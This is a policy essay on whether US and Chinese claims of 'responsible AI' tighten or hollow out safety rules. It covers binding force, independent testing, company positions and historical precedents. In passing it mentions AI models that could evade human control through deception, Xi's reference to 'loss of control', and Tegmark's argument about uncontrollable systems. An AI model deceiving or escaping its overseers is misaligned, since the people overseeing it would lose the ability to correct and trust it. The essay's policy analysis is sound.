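# Responsible AI claims in US-China competition and their effect on safety standards

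## Responsible AI claims and the requirements they may change

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and officials from each present their country's systems to the world as the ones to trust. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that "the gold standard in AI is made in America". He argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that American services are more robust and secure than competing ones and come without "embedded political orthodoxies". Five months later, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that China was acting as a "responsible major country" and improving its laws and ethical principles to keep AI "safe, secure and controllable". Xi's words are quoted from the official summary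 by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026).

Both are responsible AI claims: public statements by a state or company that its AI is safer, more ethical or more trustworthy than a rival's. These claims matter for safety because they may change the rules that developers and users of AI have to follow. Does promoting safety as a national virtue strengthen those rules, or does it weaken them while states and companies keep using the language of responsibility?

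Responsible AI claims could plausibly strengthen safety requirements or weaken them. When a government advertises safety abroad, foreign buyers and domestic critics can quote its claims back to it if its rules fall short. But the government also gets some of the credit before it writes any rule, which may reduce its incentive to write one. The same rivalry also encourages the argument that a safety rule should be dropped because it would let the other country get ahead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to making this argument in June 2026, when he told the Economic Club of New York, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us." Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that he ranked this above concerns over safety or jobs.

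Speeches alone cannot show whether responsible AI claims change safety requirements. Kratsios said in New Delhi that policies to safeguard the public are necessary to earn its trust in AI, but also that focusing policy on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, so both camps can quote him. Official documents have a similar weakness. In *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics*, Hine and Floridi (2022) ran a text-matching program on China's local AI plans and found more than 400 substantial overlaps with a single national action plan, including whole passages that cities and provinces had copied. They suggest that some of this copying was a perfunctory show of loyalty. What happened to the requirements themselves is therefore better evidence.

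### Principles, standards, laws, contracts and directives

A requirement is anything a developer or user of AI must do for safety. Officials often do not distinguish between the different kinds. In his sentence about keeping AI controllable, for example, Xi listed laws, regulations, policies, mechanisms, application norms and ethical principles, which differ widely in whom they bind.

| Kind | Who writes it | Who has to follow it | What a breach costs |
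| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principle | Heads of state, ministries, companies | Nobody, strictly speaking | Criticism |
| Technical standard | Experts in a standards body | Whoever adopts it, until a law or contract refers to it | Usually a lost certificate |
| Law or regulation | A legislature, or an agency with powers from one | Everyone the text covers in that jurisdiction | Fines, bans, sometimes prosecution |
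| Contract term | A buyer and a seller | Those two parties, in whatever country they sit | Lost payment, cancellation, a lawsuit |
| Military directive | A defence ministry or commander | The forces under that authority, and suppliers indirectly | Discipline inside the chain of command |

A principle is therefore not yet a requirement. American executive orders are hard to place in the table because the president uses them to instruct federal agencies, and they affect companies mostly through what the agencies then do.

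A proposal published in Tech Policy Press in the weeks before the Shanghai conference shows how a principle can become a requirement. It starts with the principle that AI models should be safe, which almost nobody disputes. Experts would turn that principle into a technical standard by writing tests with a pass mark, and models that passed would receive a certificate. At this stage, certification would be voluntary. The US government would then forbid cloud providers and model-sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to host a foreign open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) unless it had the certificate. A developer in Hangzhou with no office in the United States would have to pass the tests or lose much of its American distribution.

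This requires no change to the text of the standard. Only the last step makes anything compulsory, and it binds the host, which American courts can reach, though they may not be able to reach the developer. The same tests could also become binding if a health ministry wrote them into a purchase contract or a defence ministry ordered its units to use only certified models. The testing regime would cover all models, but the proposal's hosting rule applies only to foreign ones, so a Chinese company might reasonably call it a trade barrier presented as a safety measure.

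Many principles never become requirements. In November 2026, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). For that to bind an officer, each defence ministry would have to define "involved" in writing. It could mean approving every strike or only being able to stop one.

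### Five counts for judging a requirement

A requirement can change in several ways at once, and a minister announcing the change will tend to mention the favorable ones. Five dimensions cover most of what matters. Scope is the range of systems, companies and uses the requirement covers, and strictness is how much it demands of them. Binding force is whether compliance is mandatory. Independent checking is whether someone other than the developer tests compliance, and penalties are the consequences of a breach. A gain on any of these dimensions counts as strengthening in that respect. A loss counts as hollowing out if officials keep using the language of responsibility, and as weakening if they drop it, as in an open repeal.

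In a hypothetical example, a country has a rule against AI models that help people carry out cyberattacks. The government amends the rule and renames it the Trusted AI Act.

| Count | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Models that cost over $100 million to train | All models on public offer | Gain |
| Strictness | The model must refuse 99 of 100 test requests for attack code | It must refuse 90 of 100 | Loss |
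| Binding force | Law | Law | None |
| Independent checking | An accredited laboratory runs the test | The developer runs the test and files a declaration | Loss |
| Penalties | Fine of 2% of annual revenue | Fine of 4% of annual revenue | Gain |

The minister can truthfully say that the act covers more companies and doubles the fine. But counting these two gains against the two losses makes little sense, because the changes affect one another. Suppose the outside laboratory used to catch eight breaches in ten, and that under self-declaration the authorities catch one in ten. A company that broke the old rule could expect to lose 0.8 × 2%, or 1.6% of its revenue. Under the new rule it can expect to lose 0.1 × 4%, or 0.4%. The expected fine has fallen by three quarters, even though the nominal fine has doubled. An honest report would therefore include all four changes: broader scope and higher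 nominal fines, but much weaker requirements and checking.

Whether a requirement is binding can be the hardest criterion to assess, since officials may leave it vague until late in the drafting. While a US executive order on AI and cybersecurity was being drafted in 2026, Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary" on industry's participation, FedScoop reported. A final text could keep all the topics and companies named in such a draft and still make required participation voluntary.

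The counts also need a baseline. For China, one comes from Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, who wrote just after Xi's speech in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. Lu judged that China concentrates on the safety of applications and "imposes modest requirements on foundation models", the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications. Any change later credited to the speech can be compared with that assessment.

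### Whether a claim caused the change

If a requirement tightens some months after a president praises the safety of the nation's AI, the praise may be unrelated to the change.

Timing can show that a claim is wrong, but it does little to show that one is right. The US and China give different reasons for their talks on AI. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators held that the Trump administration wanted AI on the agenda in September 2026 because it feared losing the race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations in July. But the two presidents had already agreed in May to open an intergovernmental dialogue, as Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy notes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). The July partnerships may have raised the stakes in September,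 but they cannot explain an agreement made two months earlier. Bessent claims instead that the Chinese are willing to talk "because we are ahead". The timing is consistent with his claim, but so far the only evidence for it is his word.

Even when the order of events suggests that a claim influenced policy, doubt remains about the cause. In 2018 the US defence secretary, Jim Mattis, sent Trump a memo urging a national AI strategy and arguing that the country was not keeping pace with China. In February 2019 Trump signed an executive order that echoed themes of the Defense Department's own AI strategy. Hine and Floridi, who recount the episode, call direct causation "difficult to establish". That seems right, because most of a year passed between the memo and the order, and many other people wanted such an order.

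The evidence that a claim changed a rule is stronger when the officials who wrote the rule invoked the claim, for example in a preamble or at a hearing, though they may have been citing a popular reason for something they wanted anyway. The two governments also differ in how often they mention each other. Hine and Floridi counted 205 mentions of China in the full report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Among China's national AI documents, they found only one that mentioned America, a white paper on standardization, which did so eight times. The absence of the United States from a Chinese regulation is therefore weak evidence that rivalry played no part, whereas it would be more surprising for an American text shaped by rivalry not to mention China.

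The American order of 2026 also had strong rival explanations. Bessent's worries grew partly out of threats to the systems that move payments between banks, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*. Banks had worked with the Treasury and the Federal Reserve on these threats for years, and in the spring of 2026 powerful new models such as Mythos, from the American company Anthropic, added to the pressure. On 22 May, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported that the White House had delayed the order yet again, and described friction between Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, over the pace of the response to Mythos. The danger to the banks and the dispute between officials explain most of this, even if nobody was thinking about America's reputation for safe AI.

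The cause of any new Chinese rules would be similarly hard to identify. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, expects more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. If those rules come, Xi's claim of responsibility will be an obvious possible cause. Lu suggests another, that Chinese models are now good enough for their dangers to matter, but also thinks China's leaders want credibility with foreign audiences. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies suggests that any limits on access to Chinese open models might reflect fear of leaking technology. The details of the rules would help distinguish these explanations. Fear of leakage should lead to limits on what foreigners can download, while concern about safety should lead to tests that also apply to releases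 inside China.

The last check is comparison with countries that did not make the claim. Every country with banks had some reason to worry about AI-assisted hacking in 2026. If a country with no AI industry to promote tightened its rules on two of the five counts that year, and a country that promotes its AI as safe tightened on three, the claim could explain at most one of the three. Clean comparisons are scarce, however, because much of the world has now endorsed someone's language about AI. In June 2026, 35 economies signed a joint AI statement alongside a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led technology grouping that Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends against the criticism that it is unfocused and non-binding. In July, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to the Shanghai government's *Agreement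 signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

Comparing rules within one country is often more practical. If a government sets policy to impress foreign customers, it is likely to tighten requirements first on the products foreigners buy and can inspect, and last on systems they never see, such as those used by the police and the army. If all the requirements tighten at the same time, another cause is more likely.

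### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

These are the events that the cases in later sections refer back to.

- 2017: China adopts its first national AI strategy, the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- February 2019: Trump signs "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which Hine and Floridi treat as the start of a US national strategy.
- February 2023: The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) meets in The Hague.
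- October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi agree not to give AI control of nuclear weapons, an agreement that *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) ranks as the main result of their governments' AI talks.
- January 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day back in office and signs a replacement three days later, in the chronology from Fudan University.
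- February 2025: Vice President J.D. Vance addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2025: Trump announces an AI Action Plan on the 23rd, a date that Hendrix and Lennett (2026) give in *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*. Premier Li Qiang presents China's plan on the 26th, and the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* compares the two.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
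- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.
- June 2026: The Pax Silica signatories commit themselves to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, in the summary that accompanies MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).
- July 2026: WAICO's founding members sign its agreement on the 16th, and Xi opens the World AI Conference the next day.
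- September 2026: Trump and Xi agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Berkowitz (2026) covers in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and to an AI safety channel, the subject of CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. Plans for the dialogue there include shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

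## What the United States, China and AI companies claim

The US and Chinese governments both set out their claims in October 2023. On the 18th, Xi introduced a set of Chinese proposals at the Belt and Road Forum (Akin Gump, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). On the 30th, Biden signed his executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Trump has since replaced most of the American wording, while Chinese officials have mostly added to theirs.

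### The American claim under Biden and Trump

The Biden administration treated unsafe AI as a broad category. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) lists the harms of "irresponsible use" in its purpose section, including fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, weaker competition and threats to national security. Its definition of the most powerful models includes those that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that could evade human control through deception.

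Supporters made the comparison with China explicit. *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, an essay from the centre-left Washington think tank Third Way, associates the order with privacy, civil rights, free speech and the rule of law, and Chinese regulation with obedience to authority and social harmony.

Trump's January 2025 order, which replaced Biden's, has a different aim and identifies a different risk. Its policy, reprinted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, is to "sustain and enhance America's global artificial intelligence (AI) dominance", with the stated purposes of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. In the opening lines of *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump warns of only one defect, which is political. He says American systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered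 social agendas". He also told officials to review every policy, directive and regulation that agencies had issued under Biden's order, according to the text in the Federal Register (2025).

Biden and Trump both object to bias in AI, but they mean nearly opposite things by it. Biden was concerned about systems that treat some groups worse than others, for example in hiring or housing. Trump's officials think an engineer's attempt to correct for that may itself be bias. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended deleting references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's AI risk framework. It also recommended testing Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, so the American idea of a trustworthy model still includes political content.

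The word "safety" came back in 2026, largely because of hacking. Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity cites "new national security considerations" raised by the latest models and creates a voluntary framework for their developers (DLA Piper, 2026, *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order*). Bessent has done much of the public explaining. In May he said he wanted "the most innovation and the highest level of safety" (The Daily Signal, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The same month he told AI companies that the government could not absolve them of responsibility for their products (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).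 By October he was criticizing "alarmism" but conceding that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable (International Business Times, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns*).

These statements are consistent if Bessent thinks that safety depends mainly on which country leads. On that view, the danger is that another country sets the terms on which everyone uses AI, so keeping the lead is itself the safety policy. But if nothing else matters once China wins, it is hard to see what safety rule could justify slowing the leader down. In September, Trump agreed with Xi on the alert system for AI incidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent nonetheless said in November that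 he expected the dialogue with China to cover testing methods and ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command".

### The Chinese claim

The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' text of Xi's 2023 proposals, puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and holds that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, as well as "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. It names no country, but American controls on the export of advanced chips fit the description.

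By 2025 China was putting more emphasis on what it offered other countries than on what it opposed. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity", and it never uses the word "oppose", which appears four times in the 2023 text. Economists define a public good as something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop anyone from using. A model that anyone can download comes fairly close to this, but the chips and electricity needed to run it do not, which is why the plan also covers data centres, clean power and training for poorer countries.

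Sovereignty is the part of China's claim aimed most directly at other governments. Under its 2023 proposals, companies that sell AI abroad should strictly obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". A government in Africa or Southeast Asia may reasonably take this as a promise that its Chinese supplier will not lecture it. The promise also means that the supplier will obey local censorship orders as readily as privacy laws.

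In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Johanna Costigan doubts that the promise extends to everyone. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is part of China and so has no separate sovereignty to respect.

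On safety, the 2023 proposals call for testing according to a system's level of risk, and for AI that "always remains under human control" and that people can review, monitor and trace. Safety is the tenth of the 2025 plan's thirteen points, well after "bold experimentation and exploration" in the second. The tenth point covers timely risk assessments, tiered management, a testing system, shared information about threats, emergency response and more research on making models interpretable. But almost every sentence in it begins with "we need to", and it sets no deadlines or thresholds and names no responsible bodies, so nobody could breach it. China's binding rules are in its domestic regulations.

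Xi said more about risk in his Shanghai speech of July 2026. The official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), calls for early warning and emergency response systems against "inherent and secondary risks" and also urges countries to resist "overstretching the national security concept". Xi also gave concrete examples of AI as a public good, promising developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years and offering 30 countries an AI-powered weather warning system. An action plan that Chinese ministries issued the same day covers data, computing power, open-source development and digital talent, according to China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

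Xi's call to keep AI "controllable" is less clear, because in Chinese policy the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, as Rebecca Arcesati points out in the DigiChina collection. She also notes that in this speech Xi made his first known reference to "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI, probably meaning systems that run amok. She is not convinced that he shares foreign safety researchers' worry that advanced models may not pursue the goals their makers intend. Xiaomeng Lu thinks the prominence of safety in the speech is new, since it used to come near the bottom of Chinese leaders' remarks.

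American critics focus more on political control. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that Chinese authorities have so far seen model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". They cite, for example, a government think tank's safety benchmark that has a category for "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims and historical issues. Very little of this appears in China's texts for foreign audiences, which list "democracy, and freedom" among the common values of humanity.

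### The European claim

The European Union defines "trustworthy AI" in more legalistic terms than the United States or China. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission said such AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act of 2024 is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Under this definition, hiring software that unfairly rejects women would not be trustworthy, even if it put nobody in physical danger. The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

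### What the companies claim

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the best-known company version of the claim in the Washington Post in July 2024, in an article headlined *Who will control the future of AI?* He argued that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI widely or authoritarian governments would use it to tighten and extend their power, with no third option. To reach the first future, he asked for better security against the theft of models, far more data centres and power plants, a clear policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible template. In this argument, "democratic" describes the countries in the lead and has little to do with giving voters a say in how a model behaves.

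Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a tougher case three months later in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected powerful AI to bring a decisive military and economic advantage, and feared that autocracies would use it for repression and conquest. He therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would build AI quickly, secure its supply chain and keep advanced chips from adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting military superiority to pressure other countries and offer them a share in AI's benefits, drawing in more of them until the remaining opponents did better by joining than by resisting.

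The physicist Max Tegmark attacked this plan within weeks in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that if nobody knows how to control a system much smarter than people, the side that builds it first loses along with everyone else. Amodei's plan works if the democracies can use their lead to solve the control problem, but fails if the race to gain that lead leaves them too little time to do so. Both chief executives had a commercial interest in what they recommended, since more data centres and fewer chips for Chinese competitors would help their companies.

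Altman has changed his mind about regulation more than about China. In 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful models. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. That month OpenAI also started a programme to help other countries build "democratic AI" infrastructure, with the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, as its first partner.

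In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still wanted to deny China advanced chips, but he had become more worried about the democracies themselves. He argued that they should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda against their own citizens. He thought AI companies, including his own, could also abuse power. He had also made a compromise like Altman's when he told staff, in a July 2025 memo that Wired obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from Gulf states although this would probably enrich dictators.

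Chinese companies also make safety claims, usually without contrasting political systems. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary commitments that include testing their models for dangerous behavior.

### What each party means by "safe"

Part of the confusion comes from language. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, which in English usually concerns accidents, and security, which usually concerns enemies, so translators have to choose between them. A Chinese official who promises AI that is *anquan* may be thinking of faulty medical models, foreign spies or online protest.

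The larger differences are in what each party includes. The table sorts the contents of the texts and speeches above under five headings.

| Party | Catastrophic risk | Rights | Political content | Data security | National control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden administration | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Discrimination, workers' interests | Disinformation | Personal privacy | American leadership |
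| Trump administration | Mainly as a matter of national security | Free expression | "Ideological bias", Communist Party talking points | Keeping adversaries out | "Dominance" |
| China | Terrorist misuse, loss of human control | Privacy and equal treatment, stated as principles | Party positions and social stability, at home | Personal data, foreign access | Sovereignty, domestic technology |
| European Union | Systemic risks from the largest models | The core of the claim | Manipulation | Personal data | Secondary |
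| Altman and Amodei | Misuse and loss of control | Freedom from autocratic repression | Propaganda | Theft of models | A lead for democracies |

Suppose a laboratory gives two chatbots 50 questions about sensitive Chinese politics and 50 requests for code to attack a computer network. Model A refuses 48 of the political questions and 20 of the code requests, while Model B refuses 5 of the political questions and 45 of the code requests. A scores 96% and B scores 10% on a Chinese test of political content, but A scores 40% and B scores 90% on a test of resistance to hackers. Each developer can truthfully claim that its model is safer on one of the tests. If an American tester used the political questions to look for censorship, A's 48 refusals would count as failures, and its best result would become its worst.

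Keeping data and AI systems under national control can likewise make faults harder to fix. A hospital in Kenya, for example, could download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own server. Patient records would stay in the building, and neither Washington nor Beijing could switch the service off, which is a large part of what Chinese diplomats mean by sovereignty. If the hospital instead rented an American model over the internet, it would send its records abroad and could lose access if US export policy changed. But the American company could correct a dangerous fault for all its customers overnight, while a hospital running its own copy would have to find out about the fault and install the correction itself. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the hospital is more worried about being cut off or about running a faulty model.

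### Does a democracy build safer AI?

Altman and Amodei both treat AI leadership by democracies as safer. The best reason to agree is that people outside the government in a democracy can find a fault, publicize it and force a remedy, even when the government is responsible.

Anthropic presents itself as more responsible than its competitors. The Pentagon declared it a threat to the US supply chain, using a power normally reserved for foreign adversaries. In March 2026 the company won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology, the Miami Herald reported. Chinese technology companies have had less protection from their government. In 2020 the authorities stopped the share offering of the payments company Ant Group after its founder, Jack Ma, made remarks that Xi considered too dismissive of the regime, according to Third Way. The wider crackdown reduced the value of China's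 big technology companies by $1.1 trillion. Third Way blames vague laws that give officials broad discretion.

The press and the opposition matter most when the victims have little power. In the Netherlands, the tax authority screened childcare benefit applications with an algorithm that treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Journalists and a few persistent members of parliament exposed the scandal, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. According to Third Way, the Chinese government has used data from the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, without their consent to improve racial profiling technology. Nothing similar to the Dutch response has happened in China, where no newspaper could campaign against this and there is no opposition party to take it up.

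Chinese courts offer some protection against companies that collect facial data. In 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that required face scans for entry, and in November 2020 the court ordered the park to delete his facial data. The difference is therefore narrower than slogans about authoritarian AI suggest, since a Chinese citizen may well win a case against a company, though they have little hope of winning one against the party leadership.

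Several facts weigh against inferring AI safety from a country's political system. Biden's order was revoked on 20 January 2025, although the United States remained a democracy. The United States and the EU are both democratic but regulate AI very differently. Third Way, despite its confidence in American institutions, conceded during Biden's presidency that the country was "clearly behind" China and the EU on AI rules. By then, China's internet regulator had issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI in three successive years. A ruling party that fears losing control has its own reasons to require tests, although it will probably test first for threats to the party.

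The Anthropic case also supports both sides. A court restrained the government, but it needed to because elected leaders had targeted an American company with a power meant for foreign enemies. The protections also mostly don't extend to people outside the United States. A user in Nairobi or Jakarta cannot vote out an American president and would find it hard to sue an American agency.

Regime type therefore seems a fair guide to whether a state will use AI against its own citizens and whether anyone will hear about it. It is a much poorer guide to whether a particular model will help someone attack a bank or escape its developers' control, which depends on how the developer trained and tested it and on what the law required. Courts, newspapers and elections also tend to act after the damage is done. The Dutch families waited years, but compensating them was still worthwhile. That would not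 be true after an AI-assisted pandemic, and a democracy that relied on correcting its mistakes afterwards would be little better placed than its rival.

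## How claims of responsibility can strengthen requirements

Four things have to happen before a claim of responsibility produces a stricter requirement. First, the state publicly claims to be responsible. Critics at home or rivals abroad then point out that its conduct falls short of the claim. Because of this gap, the state starts to lose something it wants, such as customers, allies or votes. Finally, the state closes the gap because it would now lose more by leaving it open.

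Kratsios's claim that America makes the "gold standard" in AI could lead to stronger requirements. An Indonesian ministry considering an American model might ask which law obliges the developer to meet that standard. The question would embarrass an American diplomat a little, but it would matter in Washington only if something valuable, such as a large contract, depended on the answer. Even then, the government could respond with either a real testing rule or better promotional material.

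### Rhetorical entrapment

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described this mechanism in *The Community Trap* (2001), using a case outside technology. He asked why the European Union opened membership talks with five Central and Eastern European countries in March 1998, when most of its members had reasons to hold back. Spain and Portugal stood to lose farm subsidies and regional aid, and France had reason to fear that the newcomers would side with Germany. The candidates had little bargaining power. Trade with the EU made up roughly 40 to 65% of total trade for most of them, while trade with them averaged no more than 5% of EU members' external trade. The initial agreements reflected this imbalance, offering the candidates association with no promise of membership.

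The EU's founding treaty gave "any European state" the right to apply for membership, and Western leaders had spoken for decades of a united continent, which they did not have to act on while the Cold War made it impossible. After 1989, Eastern European politicians quoted these commitments back to them. Opponents of enlargement could not object openly without appearing never to have meant what they said. Schimmelfennig calls this rhetorical entrapment, in which people who have invoked a norm, perhaps only for advantage, have to behave as if they had taken it seriously. In his account, the opponents stopped objecting without changing their minds.

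The trap requires an earlier public commitment that critics can quote and a standard too clear for the speaker to reinterpret easily. The speaker must also care about its standing with the audience and about looking consistent. Governments can still escape by playing down the norm, redefining it, denying that it applies or appealing to a competing one. Schimmelfennig also concedes that he has no direct evidence of what the opponents were thinking, and that the main sign of a successful trap is often the absence of an objection.

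Rittberger and Schimmelfennig (2005), in *The Constitutionalization of the European Union*, tested a version of the theory on European treaty decisions from 1951 to 2004. They compared 31 cases in which governments strengthened the European Parliament or human rights with 27 in which they did not. Pressure depended most on salience, the size of the gap people perceived between what the norm demanded and what existed. Salience mattered by far more than the other conditions they expected to help: that the norm was well established, fitted domestic norms and came up in public negotiations. If the same is true of AI, a visible accident should do more to tighten rules than another summit declaration, although treaty talks among European democracies are a distant comparison.

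In Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues' *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (2024), Thomas Risse argues that rhetorical entrapment fails on governments that reject an international order or do not care about their reputation in it. When Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, appeals to shared commitments did not move Türkiye and Hungary, and purely transactional deals ended the dispute.

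The conditions under which such claims strengthen requirements hold only partly for AI. Washington and Beijing have made many public commitments, but they belong to no common group from which either fears exclusion, so the pressure to keep those commitments has to come from third countries and from their own citizens. The standard is also loose, because "safe" can mean protected against cyberattacks, discrimination or criticism of the Communist Party, and a government can usually choose a definition it already meets.

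### Civil rights and the Cold War

The Cold War provides a closer precedent. After the Second World War, the United States presented itself as the leader of the free world while many of its states required Black and white children to attend separate schools. In *Brown as a Cold War Case* (2004), the legal historian Mary Dudziak describes how this contradiction hurt the United States abroad. Soviet propaganda exploited it, and people in friendly countries raised it too. When Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas travelled to India in 1950, the first question he was asked was why America tolerated the lynching of Black people. American diplomats sent home many reports that the contradiction was damaging relations with particular countries.

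The Justice Department then took the side of the Black families in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the case against school segregation. Its brief gave harm to foreign relations as the only reason for the government's involvement. It argued that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and makes even friendly nations doubt America's commitment to democracy. In May 1954 the Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional. Every daily newspaper in India put the decision on its front page, and the Voice of America, the government's foreign broadcaster, announced it immediately.

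This is unusually good evidence that a national claim influenced a rule, because the government wrote the connection into its own legal argument. The evidence about the judges is less direct. Dudziak finds little about foreign opinion in the Court's case files and relies on the justices' letters, speeches and travel records. She also attributes the ruling to both domestic and international pressures. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) organized the lawsuits and used the country's embarrassment abroad as leverage. After the ruling, its executive secretary, Walter White, wrote to ambassadors in at least thirteen countries to collect evidence that the decision had improved America's reputation.

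The reform was shallower than the headlines suggested. In 1955 the Court said only that desegregation should proceed "with all deliberate speed", and the children who had brought the case did not yet get the right to attend a mixed school. Two years later President Dwight Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could enter Central High School, and the foreign press praised him. Arkansas then adopted a pupil placement law, which preserved much of the segregation by letting officials decide whether a child could change schools. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in southern states, but foreign newspapers that had followed Little Rock in detail did not cover those decisions.

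Dudziak concluded in *The Little Rock Crisis and Foreign Affairs* (1997) that formal equality was enough for the government insofar as foreign affairs motivated it. A hypothetical calculation shows why a government might stop there. Suppose it loses 5 units from foreign criticism. Full reform would end the criticism but lose it 10 units, while a formal change would lose it 2 and remove 4 units of the criticism. The government makes the formal change because it then loses only 3 units in total. Now suppose foreign journalists learn to see through the formal change, so that it removes only 1 unit of criticism. The total loss rises to 6, and the government does nothing. It would choose full reform only if the criticism also did more harm. If the criticism did 12 units of harm, the government would lose 12 by doing nothing, 13 by making the formal change and 10 by reforming fully. Better scrutiny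 by itself can therefore lead to less reform.

The same rivalry also helped opponents of civil rights. Anticommunists accused civil rights activists of subversion, which destroyed some activists' lives and narrowed what the movement could safely demand. Dudziak concludes that the Cold War harmed the movement but also created an opening for "limited reform". *Brown and Red* (Briker and Driver, 2022) shows that many segregationists sincerely thought keeping segregation was a Cold War necessity. They described integration as the work of a communistic central government and thought racial equality would cause the discord that Moscow wanted. Competition with a foreign power made the argument about race more important to win without determining which side would win.

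### China's binding rules

China is a natural place to test the mechanism on AI, because it prominently claims to be responsible and has many national rules. In *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations. He considers the 2023 rules on generative AI by far the most important. They require companies to register models with the government and test them extensively before releasing them to the public.

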